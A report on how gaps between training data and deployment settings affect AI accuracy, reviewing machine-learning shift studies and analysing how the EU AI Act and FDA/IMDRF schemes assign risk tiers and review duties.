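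An older study shows that the size of a drop can mislead. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or from both, and tested them at Indiana University. The network trained on both scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 in Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images, so ranking patients purely by hospital would have scored 0.861. When tested on each hospital separately, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

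The two networks each trained on one hospital had no clear drop in Indiana, but they scored 0.725 and 0.756 there, below the 0.815 of the network with the large drop. This ranking is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images. A regulator who judged the three networks by the size of their drop would have preferred the two that probably scored worse there.

### Benchmarks with a built-in gap

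Machine-learning researchers study the same question using public datasets split so that the test cases come from somewhere new. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the best known collection, contains ten datasets, including tumour slides from new hospitals, wildlife photographs from new cameras and satellite images from later years. Models trained in the ordinary way did worse on the new cases in all ten. Accuracy on tumour slides fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new one, and accuracy at completing computer code fell from 75.4% to 67.9% on unfamiliar projects.

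WILDS cannot show how often a gap lowers performance, because it selected datasets where performance fell. It also lists shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as driving images from a different place or time of day. In the tumour result, accuracy at the new hospital varied between training runs that differed only in their random settings, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. All the runs used the same training and test data, so any measure that compares datasets would have given them the same gap.

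Later benchmarks test other kinds of shift. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tests models on data from later years than their training data and reports an average drop of 20%. *TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers 15 prediction tasks on tables of records, such as hospital or financial data, and finds that losses were closely related to changes in how common each outcome was. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also studies tables and finds that the most common kind was concept shift, in which the same entries can lead to different outcomes in different places. Measures based on inputs cannot detect this, so distance from the training data may predict failures better for images than for financial or medical records.

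Some tests described as out-of-distribution have hardly any gap between the training data and the test data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests in which they withheld a chemical element or a type of crystal structure from training and had models predict the properties of the withheld materials. Most models, including simple ones, did well on most of the tests. The researchers mapped the materials by their features and found that most of the withheld materials lay in regions the training data covered well. The tests with poor results mainly involved materials outside those regions.

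This is some of the best support for measuring coverage. A new element's position relative to the training data was a better guide to failure than its newness. A regulator that relied on labels such as "new country" or "new machine" would raise many false alarms. *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026) also supports measuring coverage. As a database of optical materials grew, predictions for withheld materials improved with the number of distinct materials, but not with the number of records. But the software that built the database changed over the same period, so the study cannot isolate the effect of coverage.

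Measured familiarity does not always predict accuracy, though. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) examined 50 trained copies of a radar-image classifier. The share of images that a detector classified as familiar correlated with a copy's accuracy on only one of four datasets, and only weakly (0.30 to 0.36).

### Accuracy on the line

An ordinary test score may help predict how a model performs when the data shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did best on the old images generally still did best on the new ones.

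Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same regularity across many models and several kinds of shift, and named their paper *Accuracy on the Line* after it. When they plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, the points lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ *a* + *b* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and *a* and *b* depend on the shift. If *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 1, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data would have about 78% on shifted data, and one with 95% would have about 87%.

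If accuracy follows the line, the shift determines roughly how much accuracy a model of a given quality will lose, but the model with the best ordinary test score will still do best. A good model used across a gap can therefore make fewer errors than a mediocre one used on familiar cases. In the example, the 95% model still beats a competitor that is right on 85% of familiar cases, so the size of the gap would be a poor basis for comparing the two products. Finding *a* and *b* takes more than ordinary test scores. It requires labelled cases from the new setting, or a good reason to think that the setting resembles one where someone has already measured the line.

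The linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation on the WILDS tumour slides and on some artificially corrupted images. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues found cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse under shift. This can happen when a model gains accuracy from a pattern that exists only in the training data. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also reverse the relation.

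Zech and colleagues had deliberately produced a similar breakdown. They built training sets in which pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Networks trained on these sets did better than one trained on equal rates when tested on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana. They scored higher at the two hospitals because they had learned which one had more pneumonia.

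For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link between familiar and unfamiliar performance as so strong that researchers must remove it statistically before they can study anything else. But specialised training can break this link. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared a model given extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with the model it started from. The specialised model did much better on questions like those in its training, but its lead shrank as the questions became more distant in meaning, and it did worse than the original model on the unfamiliar sets. AI agents also rank differently from one test to another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between the rankings on six benchmarks.

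### Do large pretrained models close the gap?

Developers now often start from a large model trained on broad internet data, which ought to leave fewer gaps. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP and a standard network both had 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, but on sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP had 60.2% and the standard network 25.2%.

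CLIP might have learned a more general idea of each object, or its training data might have included many sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training new CLIP models only on natural photographs, after filtering out drawings, paintings and other renditions. These models lost much of CLIP's advantage on such images. Internet-scale training had reduced the drop in performance largely because the training data already included the kinds of images that were supposed to be unfamiliar.

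How often a concept appears in the training data matters, as well as whether it appears at all. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in five large training sets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Each equal gain in performance required multiplying the number of examples, so models remained weak on rare concepts even with enormous datasets. In the materials study by Li, Rubungo and colleagues, adding more training data barely improved results on tests outside the regions that data covered, and sometimes made them worse.

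These results suggest that coverage still predicts errors in large models, although the gaps are smaller and harder to find. Researchers could run these tests because they could search or replace the training data. Outsiders can do neither with the leading commercial models, so they cannot tell whether a good result on an unusual task reflects a general ability or thousands of similar examples in the training data.

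### Failures on familiar data

A system can also do serious harm with no coverage gap. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores than their health warranted. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of this group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

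The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Its developer repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A coverage measure would not have flagged a gap, because the data included Black patients and their records and costs. More data would only have improved the prediction of costs. The bias fell by 84% when the researchers and the developer changed the algorithm's target from cost to a combination of cost and health.

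Epic's first sepsis model had a related fault, because it relied on billing codes and treatment timing, which are also imperfect substitutes for the illness. A regulator that relaxed its review whenever the training data covered a system's use well would have relaxed it for the health-cost algorithm, which affected a very large number of patients.

Many failures have causes other than the data or the target. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised by the FDA. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone. Problems with how people used the devices were among the strongest warning signs.

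### From a gap to a risk of harm

To turn a measured gap into a probability of failure, a regulator would need error rates for similar products at several known distances from their training data. The reviews of hospital models lack these rates because they record only whether a hospital was new. At present, a regulator who finds a large gap can generally expect lower accuracy and has reason to distrust the maker's test results. The regulator cannot predict, for example, that the product will miss 10% more cases, unless someone has already measured how its error rate changes with the size of that kind of shift.

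Recall records cover hundreds of products, but they mostly allow only a crude comparison between products that were tested clinically and products that were not. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. But the odds were 5.9 times as high for devices made by publicly traded companies, so recalls clearly depend on more than the quality of the evidence. Ren and colleagues found that makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjustment for other device features, the estimated risk for a typical product in its first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the difference. The two teams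 studied largely the same devices, so their results are not independent.

Severity depends on what happens after an error, which the distance between datasets doesn't measure. In the Swiss mammography study, with the shared cut-off, the average of the algorithm's accuracy on women with cancer and its accuracy on women without it was only slightly lower on Philips images (80.5%) than on Siemens images (83.7%). But the algorithm missed 34% of the cancers on Philips images, compared with 9.5% on Siemens images, while it wrongly flagged 5% of healthy women instead of 23%. The move from Siemens to Philips images had replaced false alarms with missed cancers, which are usually far more harmful. The opposite change would have burdened radiologists and worried patients, but it would have missed fewer tumours. A regulator could learn which change had happened only from cases with confirmed diagnoses.

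Even then, the harm from each error is often unknown. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the vast majority of FDA-cleared AI devices have no linked prospective study of whether patients fared better. So regulators must judge severity mainly from the intended use, such as whether a doctor checks the output and how quickly an untreated patient would get worse.

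A list of the conditions that the training data doesn't cover can still help with that judgement, because it shows who would be harmed by the errors. An algorithm that misses 10% of cancers at random spreads the risk over everyone screened. If it misses many more cancers in images from one make of machine, the risk falls on the women whose local clinic owns that machine, and they may go back to the same clinic for every screening.

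## What decides the risk tier under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU AI Act, a system's risk tier depends mainly on its intended purpose. Training coverage matters only once a system is classed as high-risk, under one of the duties that then apply. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. This definition would allow coverage a larger role, because a coverage gap usually makes errors, and therefore harm, more likely. But the rules that sort systems into tiers rarely require anyone to estimate how likely a particular product is to fail.

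Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended it in July 2026. The amendment barely changed the classification rules, but it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

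### From banned practices to transparency duties

Classification starts with Article 5, which bans certain practices. They include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or school other than for medical or safety reasons. These bans depend on what a system does and to whom. Such a social-scoring system is illegal even if its training data represent the whole population perfectly.

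The 2026 amendment added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system intended to make such material. Without reasonable safeguards, they also may not sell one whose design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible output. A system's training can therefore help decide whether selling it is legal, but the concern is what the model has learned to produce rather than what its training data left out.

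The European Commission's online text of *Article 6* gives two ways for a system to become high-risk. One is that the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The 2026 amendment narrowed "safety component" to exclude software used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception depends on how severe the effects of a failure would be, not on how likely the software is to fail.

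The other way a system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system falls under Annex III if its provider intends it for one of those uses.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not pose a significant risk of harm. This looks like an opening for evidence about coverage, but a provider can use the exemption only if the system does one of four things:

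- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

All four conditions concern how much the system contributes to a decision. They apply equally whether the system was trained on the kind of people it will assess or on a different population. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as performance at work, never qualifies for the exemption.

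The Commission can add conditions to this exemption if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. So it could in principle exempt systems with very good coverage, but the evidence would be hard to find, since good coverage did not prevent the bias in the American health-cost algorithm.

Article 50 sets transparency duties that are separate from the high-risk list. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Deployers must label deepfakes and inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They also depend on what the system does, and they can apply to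 high-risk systems too. General-purpose models have their own rules, based on capability.

### How a provider's description can change the tier

Almost every step above depends on the intended purpose, which the provider declares in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The legal definition includes "the specific context and conditions of use", so a provider can specify a country, a type of workplace or a group of people. But these details rarely affect the tier, since recruiting nurses in Finland and recruiting cashiers in Spain both count as recruitment.

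How broadly a provider presents a system can affect its risk tier. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful across many contexts without consistently excluding the high-risk ones, particularly where high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not prevent this classification if the provider's examples or marketing promoted them.

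This is the closest the classification comes to considering openness, but it concerns how many uses a provider invites, not how many situations the system might encounter. For example, an app that identifies garden plants from anyone's photographs, in any season or light, works in an open environment but stays out of the high-risk tier, whereas a system that checks exam answers in one fixed format works in a closed environment and can still be high-risk.

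The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline, and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, which publishes guidance on complying with the Act, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

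### What the Commission considers when it changes the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III within the eight existing areas if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already there. The copy of *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists eleven criteria for judging that risk. None of them mentions training coverage, test coverage or whether the environment is open.

Several criteria concern the people affected: how badly the system could harm them, whether they can avoid its decisions, how much power the deployer has over them, and whether anyone can reverse the result. Others concern how widely organisations use the system, how autonomously it acts, what benefits it brings, and what protection other laws already give.

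The criterion with the most promising wording is the "nature and amount of the data processed and used by the AI system", which could be read to include training data. However, it singles out sensitive personal data, such as health records, which suggests that it is meant to address privacy. The amount of sensitive data a system processes does not determine the size of its coverage gap.

Evidence about training-data coverage could still affect the risk tier indirectly. The Act lists life and health insurance pricing as high-risk, but not home insurance pricing. Suppose home insurance models trained on city households began to overcharge rural ones. Documented complaints would count under the criterion on past harm and serious concerns about future harm, and the effect on rural households would count under the one on disproportionate harm to a particular group.

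Even then, the Commission would be classifying a type of use. If it added home-insurance pricing to the list, models with excellent rural data would become high-risk along with the others. The criteria therefore cannot be used to distinguish two products with the same purpose, however different their training data are.

### Coverage as a duty on high-risk systems

Coverage matters much more clearly after classification. The Commission's text of *Article 10* requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. Providers must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them. Because the duty applies to both training and test data, a provider cannot satisfy it with a good local test set alone.

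Article 10(4) more specifically requires the data to take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends people to use the system. The Act does not define these four words, but the skin classifier illustrates how they might apply. Using it in a new country changes the geographical setting, and moving it from a specialist clinic to a family doctor changes the contextual one. The behavioural setting changes if patients, rather than trained staff, take the photographs. The functional setting changes if people use a classifier built to support a diagnosis to decide who needs an appointment.

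The data must take the setting into account only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", so a provider that declares a narrow purpose needs less data. The Act also sets no minimum coverage and names no way to measure it. A provider could report missing combinations of features, but the Act has no equivalent to the complete coverage that Stefani and colleagues' aviation procedure requires.

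Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could supply some of this detail. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The 2026 regulation cites delays to the standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. It also requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the Act and existing product laws. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this would spare companies from following two separate sets.

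The new dates are fixed and do not depend on progress with the standards. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, but Parliament and the Council rejected this. If the standard on data is not ready by December 2027, providers will have to decide for themselves what counts as sufficiently representative.

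The Act gives providers an incentive to use local data, but using it does not change a system's risk tier. Under *Article 42*, also in the Commission's text, a system trained and tested on data reflecting its intended setting is presumed to comply with Article 10(4). The presumption does not cover accuracy or the general requirement of representative data. Foreign data are still legal, and a provider that trained its system abroad can try to show without the presumption that its data take the new setting into account, for instance with a smaller local dataset.

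Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and as much resilience as possible to errors or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. This could apply to an unfamiliar input in an open environment. But the article does not specify how far an input may depart from the training data before a failure becomes excusable, or require a detector for such inputs.

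Deployers learn about a system's limits mainly from its instructions. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy the provider found in testing, any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions, so any exclusion of a population limits how they may use the system. But the provider chooses the limit and has a commercial reason to make it as wide as its evidence allows.

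Under Article 26(4), deployers that control a system's input data (the data it receives in use) must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This differs from checking whether the training data represent the inputs. A hospital can meet the duty by sending a scanner's images to a system designed for images of that kind, even if the training data contain none from that make of scanner. Most deployers could not check for such a gap because they never see the training data.

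These data duties do not apply directly to some systems that work in the most open environments. The Act leaves the requirements for cars and aircraft to transport law, and the 2026 amendment treats machinery similarly. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, including medical devices, it can limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

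### Does a new population require a new assessment?

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new one after a "substantial modification". This is the Act's main re-review trigger, and its definition, in Article 3(23), has three parts:

- Someone changes the system after its release.
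- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the original assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

The definition fits a change to the software better than a change in the people it is used on. If a deployer uses the same software on a new population, accuracy may fall below what Article 15 requires, but it is doubtful that anyone has changed the system.

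Schnurr (2026) illustrates the difficulty in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. The paper is part of a series that had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In its main example, a retailer buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, gives it performance and attendance records that were absent from its training data, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification because the purpose, data and functions all change.

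The answer becomes less clear when only one thing changes. If the retailer leaves the tool alone but extends it from shop jobs to every role it advertises, this could open a large coverage gap, because the training data may contain no accountants or engineers. If the retailer instead retrains the tool each year on the latest twelve months of applications, this could reduce a gap but might also shift performance between demographic groups. Retraining plainly changes the system, but extending it to new roles may not. A trigger that depends on software changes can therefore apply to retraining intended to reduce a coverage gap without applying to the extension that created it.

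A provider can avoid the first problem by describing the annual retraining in its original assessment, because the retraining then isn't a substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes the same allowance for systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment.

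A coverage gap can also open in a system that nobody has modified. Another of Schnurr's examples is a hospital that links several AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, which improves its accuracy for elderly people. The ward system now receives risk scores with a different distribution from those in its validation data, so its alarms may become less reliable. The recalibration was in an approved plan and is probably not a substantial modification. The ward system, which has the new gap, was not modified at all.

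### A hiring tool that changes country

Suppose a Dutch company trains a tool on job applications to retailers in the Netherlands, and a retailer in Portugal uses it to rank applicants. Many of the schools, qualifications and previous employers in the Portuguese applications do not appear in the training data.

The tool is high-risk in both countries because Annex III covers recruitment, and the exemption does not apply because the tool profiles people. It is not part of a regulated product, and ranking job applicants is not a banned practice, although a feature that inferred their emotions from video could be. The tool would still be high-risk if the company had trained it on applications from every country in the EU.

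The legal consequences depend on the purpose the company declared. If its instructions say the tool is for applicants in the Netherlands, Dutch data may be enough for Article 10, and the company can rely on the presumption in Article 42. The Portuguese retailer would then be breaking the instructions. It might also be breaching Article 26(4), because Portuguese applications are poor inputs for a tool meant to rank Dutch ones.

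It is debatable whether the retailer has also substantially modified the tool. The definition of intended purpose includes the context of use, so use in a new country could count as a new purpose. Under the Act, a purpose can also change when the software doesn't. According to the Commission's text of *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Schnurr applies this rule to a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system without altering the underlying technology.

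The opposing argument is stronger. A substantial modification requires a change to the system, and the retailer has made none. The provider also specifies the intended purpose, and the Act already has a term for foreseeable use outside it, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If using the tool in another country counted as substantial modification, the retailer would become the provider and would need to show that the tool, including its training data, complied. That is a heavy burden for using unaltered software. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the question.

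The position is clearer if the Dutch company itself rewrites the instructions to include Portugal. This changes the purpose it assessed, which is a good reason to require a new assessment unless the original one planned for the expansion. A company could plan for it by listing the countries it hopes to enter and the local data and tests it would need for each.

The company might instead have declared from the start that the tool was for job applicants anywhere in the EU. The move to Portugal would then be within the declared purpose, so it would not trigger a new assessment, and the question would be whether the first one was good enough. Article 10 would have required data suitable for Portugal from the beginning, so the company would already be in breach if its data were too specific to the Netherlands.

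That first assessment may get little outside scrutiny. For hiring tools, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, without an independent body. A Portuguese authority could later investigate and order corrections, but it would need a reason to do so. The retailer would struggle to detect errors because it never learns how well rejected candidates would have done. It could compare the tool's rankings with its recruiters' rankings, but agreement would not prove that either had chosen the best people.

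A public employer, such as a Portuguese city council, would also have to assess a high-risk hiring tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment would have to cover which groups the tool was likely to affect in that specific context. If those groups changed, the council would have to review and update the assessment, but it would not have to examine the training data. These requirements would not apply to an ordinary private retailer.

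The date of the tool's first sale could matter more than any of this. Under the amended Article 111, a listed high-risk system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. According to Recital 39 of the amendment, the exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. If the Dutch company lawfully sold its first copy in November 2027, it could apparently sell an identical copy to the Portuguese retailer in 2029 without meeting Article 10. The coverage gap would not prevent this, because only a significant design change ends the exemption. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

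If an American company first sold its tool in Europe in 2029, the tool would need a conformity assessment for its European purpose before the sale. The move from the Netherlands to Portugal requires no such assessment, because the Act treats the EU as a single market even though its labour markets differ.

### Are the tiers really based on risk?

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (European Journal of Risk Regulation, 2024) that important parts of the Act are not truly risk-based. He objects that the Act uses closed categories fixed in advance instead of assessing the risk of each case. He also argues that the categories have little empirical basis and that the Act does not properly compare risks with benefits.

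The hiring tool illustrates the first objection, because it is classified the same way in Portugal and the Netherlands even though its probability of error may be much higher in Portugal. The objection about benefits needs some qualification, because Article 7 requires the Commission to consider benefits when it changes the list. However, a provider cannot use the benefits of its own product to leave the high-risk tier.

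Ebers thinks the Act's existing tools, such as guidelines, standards and the Commission's powers to amend the lists, are enough to bring it closer to a risk-based approach. One way to do this for coverage is through the risk-management duty in Article 9, which requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and so to consider how likely harm is. A standard could require more local testing as the coverage gap grows, without moving any system to another tier.

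Defenders of fixed lists can reply that a provider needs to know its tier before it collects any data, because the tier determines what data the law requires. If the tier depended on coverage, a company would have to measure its coverage gap to find out whether it had a duty to examine that gap. A list of uses avoids this circular requirement. EU lawmakers showed a similar preference for certainty in 2026, when they replaced the Commission's flexible starting date with fixed ones.

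The lists are less certain in practice than this defence implies. The Commission's draft guidelines run to 451 numbered paragraphs, and some of Schnurr's examples remain unclear. In one, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant, and some human-resources staff use it to summarise applications and compare candidates' skills, but still rank the candidates themselves. If this use is enough to turn the assistant into a recruitment system, the company may have become the provider of a high-risk system without building or selling one.

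## What decides the level of review for medical software at the FDA?

The FDA, like the EU, starts with the intended use. It puts each type of medical device in one of three classes, based on that use and how much regulation the type needs to be reasonably safe and effective. A product's training data does not affect its class, but how well the data covers the product's use affects the evidence the maker has to provide, the limits on the label and sometimes whether a change needs a new review.

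### Classes and review routes

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines the classes by the controls that a type of device needs. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only general controls, which include registration with the FDA and truthful labels. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for each type, often requiring particular tests or warnings. A device belongs in class III if there is too little information to show that these controls are enough, and if it also supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing ill health, or presents a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Implanted pacemakers are in class III.

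Most class I devices need no review before sale. Most class II devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness directly. A new device with no earlier equivalent starts in class III, however low its risk, but the maker can ask the FDA to move it to class I or II through the De Novo route.

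This default is the closest the system comes to raising a tier because of missing knowledge, but that knowledge is about the type of device. Once the FDA has put the first product of a type in class II, makers of later products can use it as their point of comparison, even if they trained their own on quite different data.

Software that marks possible signs of pneumonia on a chest X-ray for a radiologist to consider is normally in class II. It belongs to a type called medical image analysers, which the FDA moved down from class III in 2020, as it did with skin-lesion software in 2026. Under the special controls for this type, the test data must contain enough cases from important groups to measure performance in each one. Those groups include patients with other diseases and images taken in different ways. The label must describe the intended patients and compatible equipment, and warn of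 situations in which the software may fail.

These controls are more specific than the EU's requirement for "sufficiently representative" data, because they call for performance figures for separate groups. But they apply to the test data, not the training data, so a maker could meet them with a model trained entirely on other kinds of patients, provided it did well enough in the tests.

### The international grid

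Congress created the three classes in 1976, long before most medical software existed. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators then chaired by the head of the FDA's device centre, published a scheme for software in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The scheme, known as N12 after its document number, covers software that has a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. It assigns a category from I to IV, with IV having the greatest impact on patients or public health:

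| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The columns describe how much the software's output matters to a decision. Software that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action. Software that drives management helps with a diagnosis or treatment, or decides which patients need attention first. Software that only informs management does not lead to immediate or near-term action.

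The rows describe how serious the patient's situation is. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if accuracy is important to avoid unnecessary procedures or lasting harm, but doctors usually have time to notice a mistake. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and need only minor treatment. If pneumonia in otherwise healthy adults counts as serious, the X-ray reader is in category II.

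The IMDRF's categories don't correspond to the FDA's classes. Category IV includes software that diagnoses a skin lesion as malignant or benign, and category III includes software that supplies pictures and measurements to support a clinician's diagnosis. The FDA's class II includes software that helps trained physicians assess suspicious lesions.

Patients affect the category mainly through their fragility, which can make a situation critical. A serious situation also counts as critical if people without medical training use the software with no specialist to help them.

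Before presenting the grid, IMDRF lists sixteen factors that can raise or lower the danger to patients. One is the level of clinical evidence and how much confidence it deserves, and a coverage gap would reduce that confidence. But confidence in the evidence is not one of the grid's two dimensions, and IMDRF states that factors outside those dimensions do not influence the category. Two programs that read X-rays for the same purpose are therefore in the same category even if one maker tested at fifty hospitals and the other at one.

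The grid also has no legal force at the FDA. IMDRF says it is not a regulatory classification, and the FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* presents it as a "possible" framework. The FDA did adopt a related IMDRF document on clinical evaluation as guidance, but said that doing so did not change what it currently expects in submissions.

### Population and setting as sources of risk

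In January 2025, IMDRF supplemented the grid with *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, known as N81. It helps makers and regulators describe a product in enough detail to work out how it could cause harm, but gives no guidance on classification.

N81 treats both the population and the setting as sources of risk. Two otherwise identical products count as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. IMDRF suggests that makers consider how diverse the intended patients are, how well the software's information has to generalise across them, and whether the setting is uncontrolled or unconventional. Lighting and background noise can also matter.

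IMDRF applies these ideas to hypothetical software that looks for early signs of diabetes in electronic health records. Its intended patients come from the general public, so it may have to handle a wide variety of people. But limiting it to healthcare settings with electronic records reduces the variety of conditions it has to work in. This second point is about openness, as this report uses the term, and IMDRF treats the more closed setting as less risky.

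In another pair of examples, software tracks tremor in people with Parkinson's disease. One version gets its measurements from a regulated medical device and the other from a consumer wearable. IMDRF considers the second likely to present more hazards, because the software's maker may not control how the wearable performs or changes.

Training data get much less attention and appear mainly under explainability, among the facts that may help someone evaluate an output. N81 also raises the question of whether the data the software processes reflect the population it will serve, but this concerns the inputs during use. A maker could work through all of IMDRF's suggested questions, which are optional, without comparing its training data with the patients it intends the software for.

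N81 also includes a method of estimating risk that is much less affected by a coverage gap. Experts do not broadly agree on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, so IMDRF suggests setting that probability to 1 and, if possible, using other factors to estimate the probability of harm.

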